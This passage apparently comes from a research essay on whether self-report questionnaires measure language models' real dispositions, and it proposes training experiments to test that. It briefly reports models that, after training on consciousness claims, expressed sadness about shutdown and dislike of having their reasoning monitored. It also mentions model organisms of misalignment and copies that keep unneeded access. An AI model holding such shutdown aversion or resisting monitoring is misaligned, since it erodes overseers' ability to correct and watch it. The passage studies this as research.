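In the last row, conduct training lowers the rating by 0.5, from 3.5 to 3.0 without self-description training and from 2.5 to 2.0 with it. Self-description training lowers the rating by 1.0, which is two-thirds of the total drop of 1.5. The copy with both kinds of training, which most resembles a commercial assistant, can't show this split on its own because its rating is 2.0 in every row.

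The table is based on the assumption that each kind of training changes only its target, which is unlikely. Training on insecure code changed how models talked about people, and training on self-descriptions can also have effects beyond its target. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) describes a study by Chua and colleagues that trained models on claims of consciousness. The models then also expressed sadness about being shut down and a dislike of having their reasoning monitored, neither of which appeared in the training text. They remained "cooperative and helpful" on practical tasks, but that doesn't show whether they would act to avoid a shutdown.

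The researcher therefore has to measure each copy's conduct on new tasks. Suppose the control copy keeps unneeded access 60% of the time, the conduct copy 20% and the self-description copy 45%. Self-description training has then reduced this behavior by 15 percentage points, three-eighths of the 40-point reduction from conduct training. If the rating falls by 1.5 in the conduct copy, a rating that measures conduct should fall by about 0.56 in the self-description copy. If it also falls by 1.5 in the self-description copy, the other 0.94 is self-presentation.

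Parts of this design already exist. Plunkett and colleagues compared a control model with one trained on behavior. The correlation was higher after training (0.54 against 0.10), as it should be for a measure of behavior. They didn't train a model to report weights it doesn't use. Doing so would have shown how easily false self-descriptions override accurate ones.

*"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) comes close to providing a self-description copy. It trained models on questionnaires filled in to give the highest possible score for Machiavellianism, narcissism or psychopathy, and made counterparts without those traits. Opposite versions are useful because they would expose a measure that shifts in the same direction after any training. A full experiment would also need several training runs per copy, since two runs on the same data can produce somewhat different models.

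### Withholding the human text

The four copies can show what affects a questionnaire's results, but they all start from a model that has read vast amounts of human writing. Another approach, which Schneider and Turner's proposed test for consciousness relies on, is to train a model without the text it might imitate. If a system had never read about minds and still came up with the idea of surviving the death of its body, it could hardly have copied the idea from us.

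Birch's objection was the amount of text to check. Another difficulty is that even a perfect search for explicit passages would miss a great deal, because a novel can convey what a person fears or wants without naming it.

Researchers who study values could remove less from the training data. Removing questionnaires and discussions of their results would rule out recall, but writing new items does that with less work. Removing people's statements about their own values would take out many examples of how self-descriptions go together, but the model could still learn from news reports and fiction that daring people tend to break rules. Removing everything about daring and rules would leave the model unable to understand the questions.

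Testing the link between two values is more practical. A researcher could train a small model on text that discusses excitement and obedience but leaves out passages where one person's attitude to both is clear. The researcher would train a second model with the same amount of unrelated text removed instead, to control for the amount of training text. If only the second model rated excitement and obedience as opposites, the human pattern would probably have come from the passages removed from the first model's text. If both did, either the filter missed too many of those passages or the pattern has another source, such as the meanings of the words.

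The filter would also have to cover writing about AI. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a shared picture of how assistants behave from text about assistants. A model trained on no text about human modesty could still describe itself as a modest chatbot.

### Dispositions with no human precedent

Researchers can also test dispositions that human text doesn't contain, instead of removing the text. Plunkett and colleagues did this with random weights. Berg and Kaiser used arbitrary zones, which they made more or less attractive by steering. Models couldn't have learned from human text whether Zone W6 is better than Zone H0, but they could still draw on the human idea of a pleasant place.

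Training a model to reverse a human pattern would be more informative. People who value excitement tend to care less about rules. Suppose a researcher trains 40 copies of a model, some to choose novel options and keep every rule, and others to do neither. Tests on new tasks confirm that choosing novel options and keeping rules correlate at +0.6 across the copies. The copies then complete Schwartz's questionnaire. Their ratings of excitement and obedience should correlate positively if they reflect the copies' conduct, and negatively if they reflect patterns in human text.

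In this experiment, a close match to Schwartz's circle would be evidence that the questionnaire doesn't measure the copies' dispositions. An ordinary model should produce the circle whether its answers are valid measurements or mimicry, but the copies should produce it only if their answers are mimicry.

The training might fail, because a model that learns to seek novelty could also start breaking rules, as daring people do. The researcher would see this in the new tasks. Success would not rule out simulation, since a model can play an adventurous character who never breaks a rule.

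### What a failure would mean

If the conduct copy gives up control more often but its rating of power doesn't change, the rating has failed to detect a disposition that we know is there. That is a flaw in the measure, and the unchanged rating is no evidence that the model lacks the disposition. A developer would also have little reason to trust the same rating from an ordinary assistant, whose disposition may be weaker and harder to isolate.

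When nobody has planted the disposition, a failure is much less informative. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of models with the disposition would pass a demanding test and 5% of mimics would. If the probability that a model has the disposition is 25% before the test, a pass raises it to 67%, but a failure lowers it only to 20%, because most models with the disposition fail too.

A failed test is especially hard to interpret when researchers have withheld text from a model's training data, because the model may lack the words to describe itself. A child who shares her toys but has never heard the word "generous" would do badly on a questionnaire about generosity, so we would have to watch what she does with her toys to find out whether she is generous.
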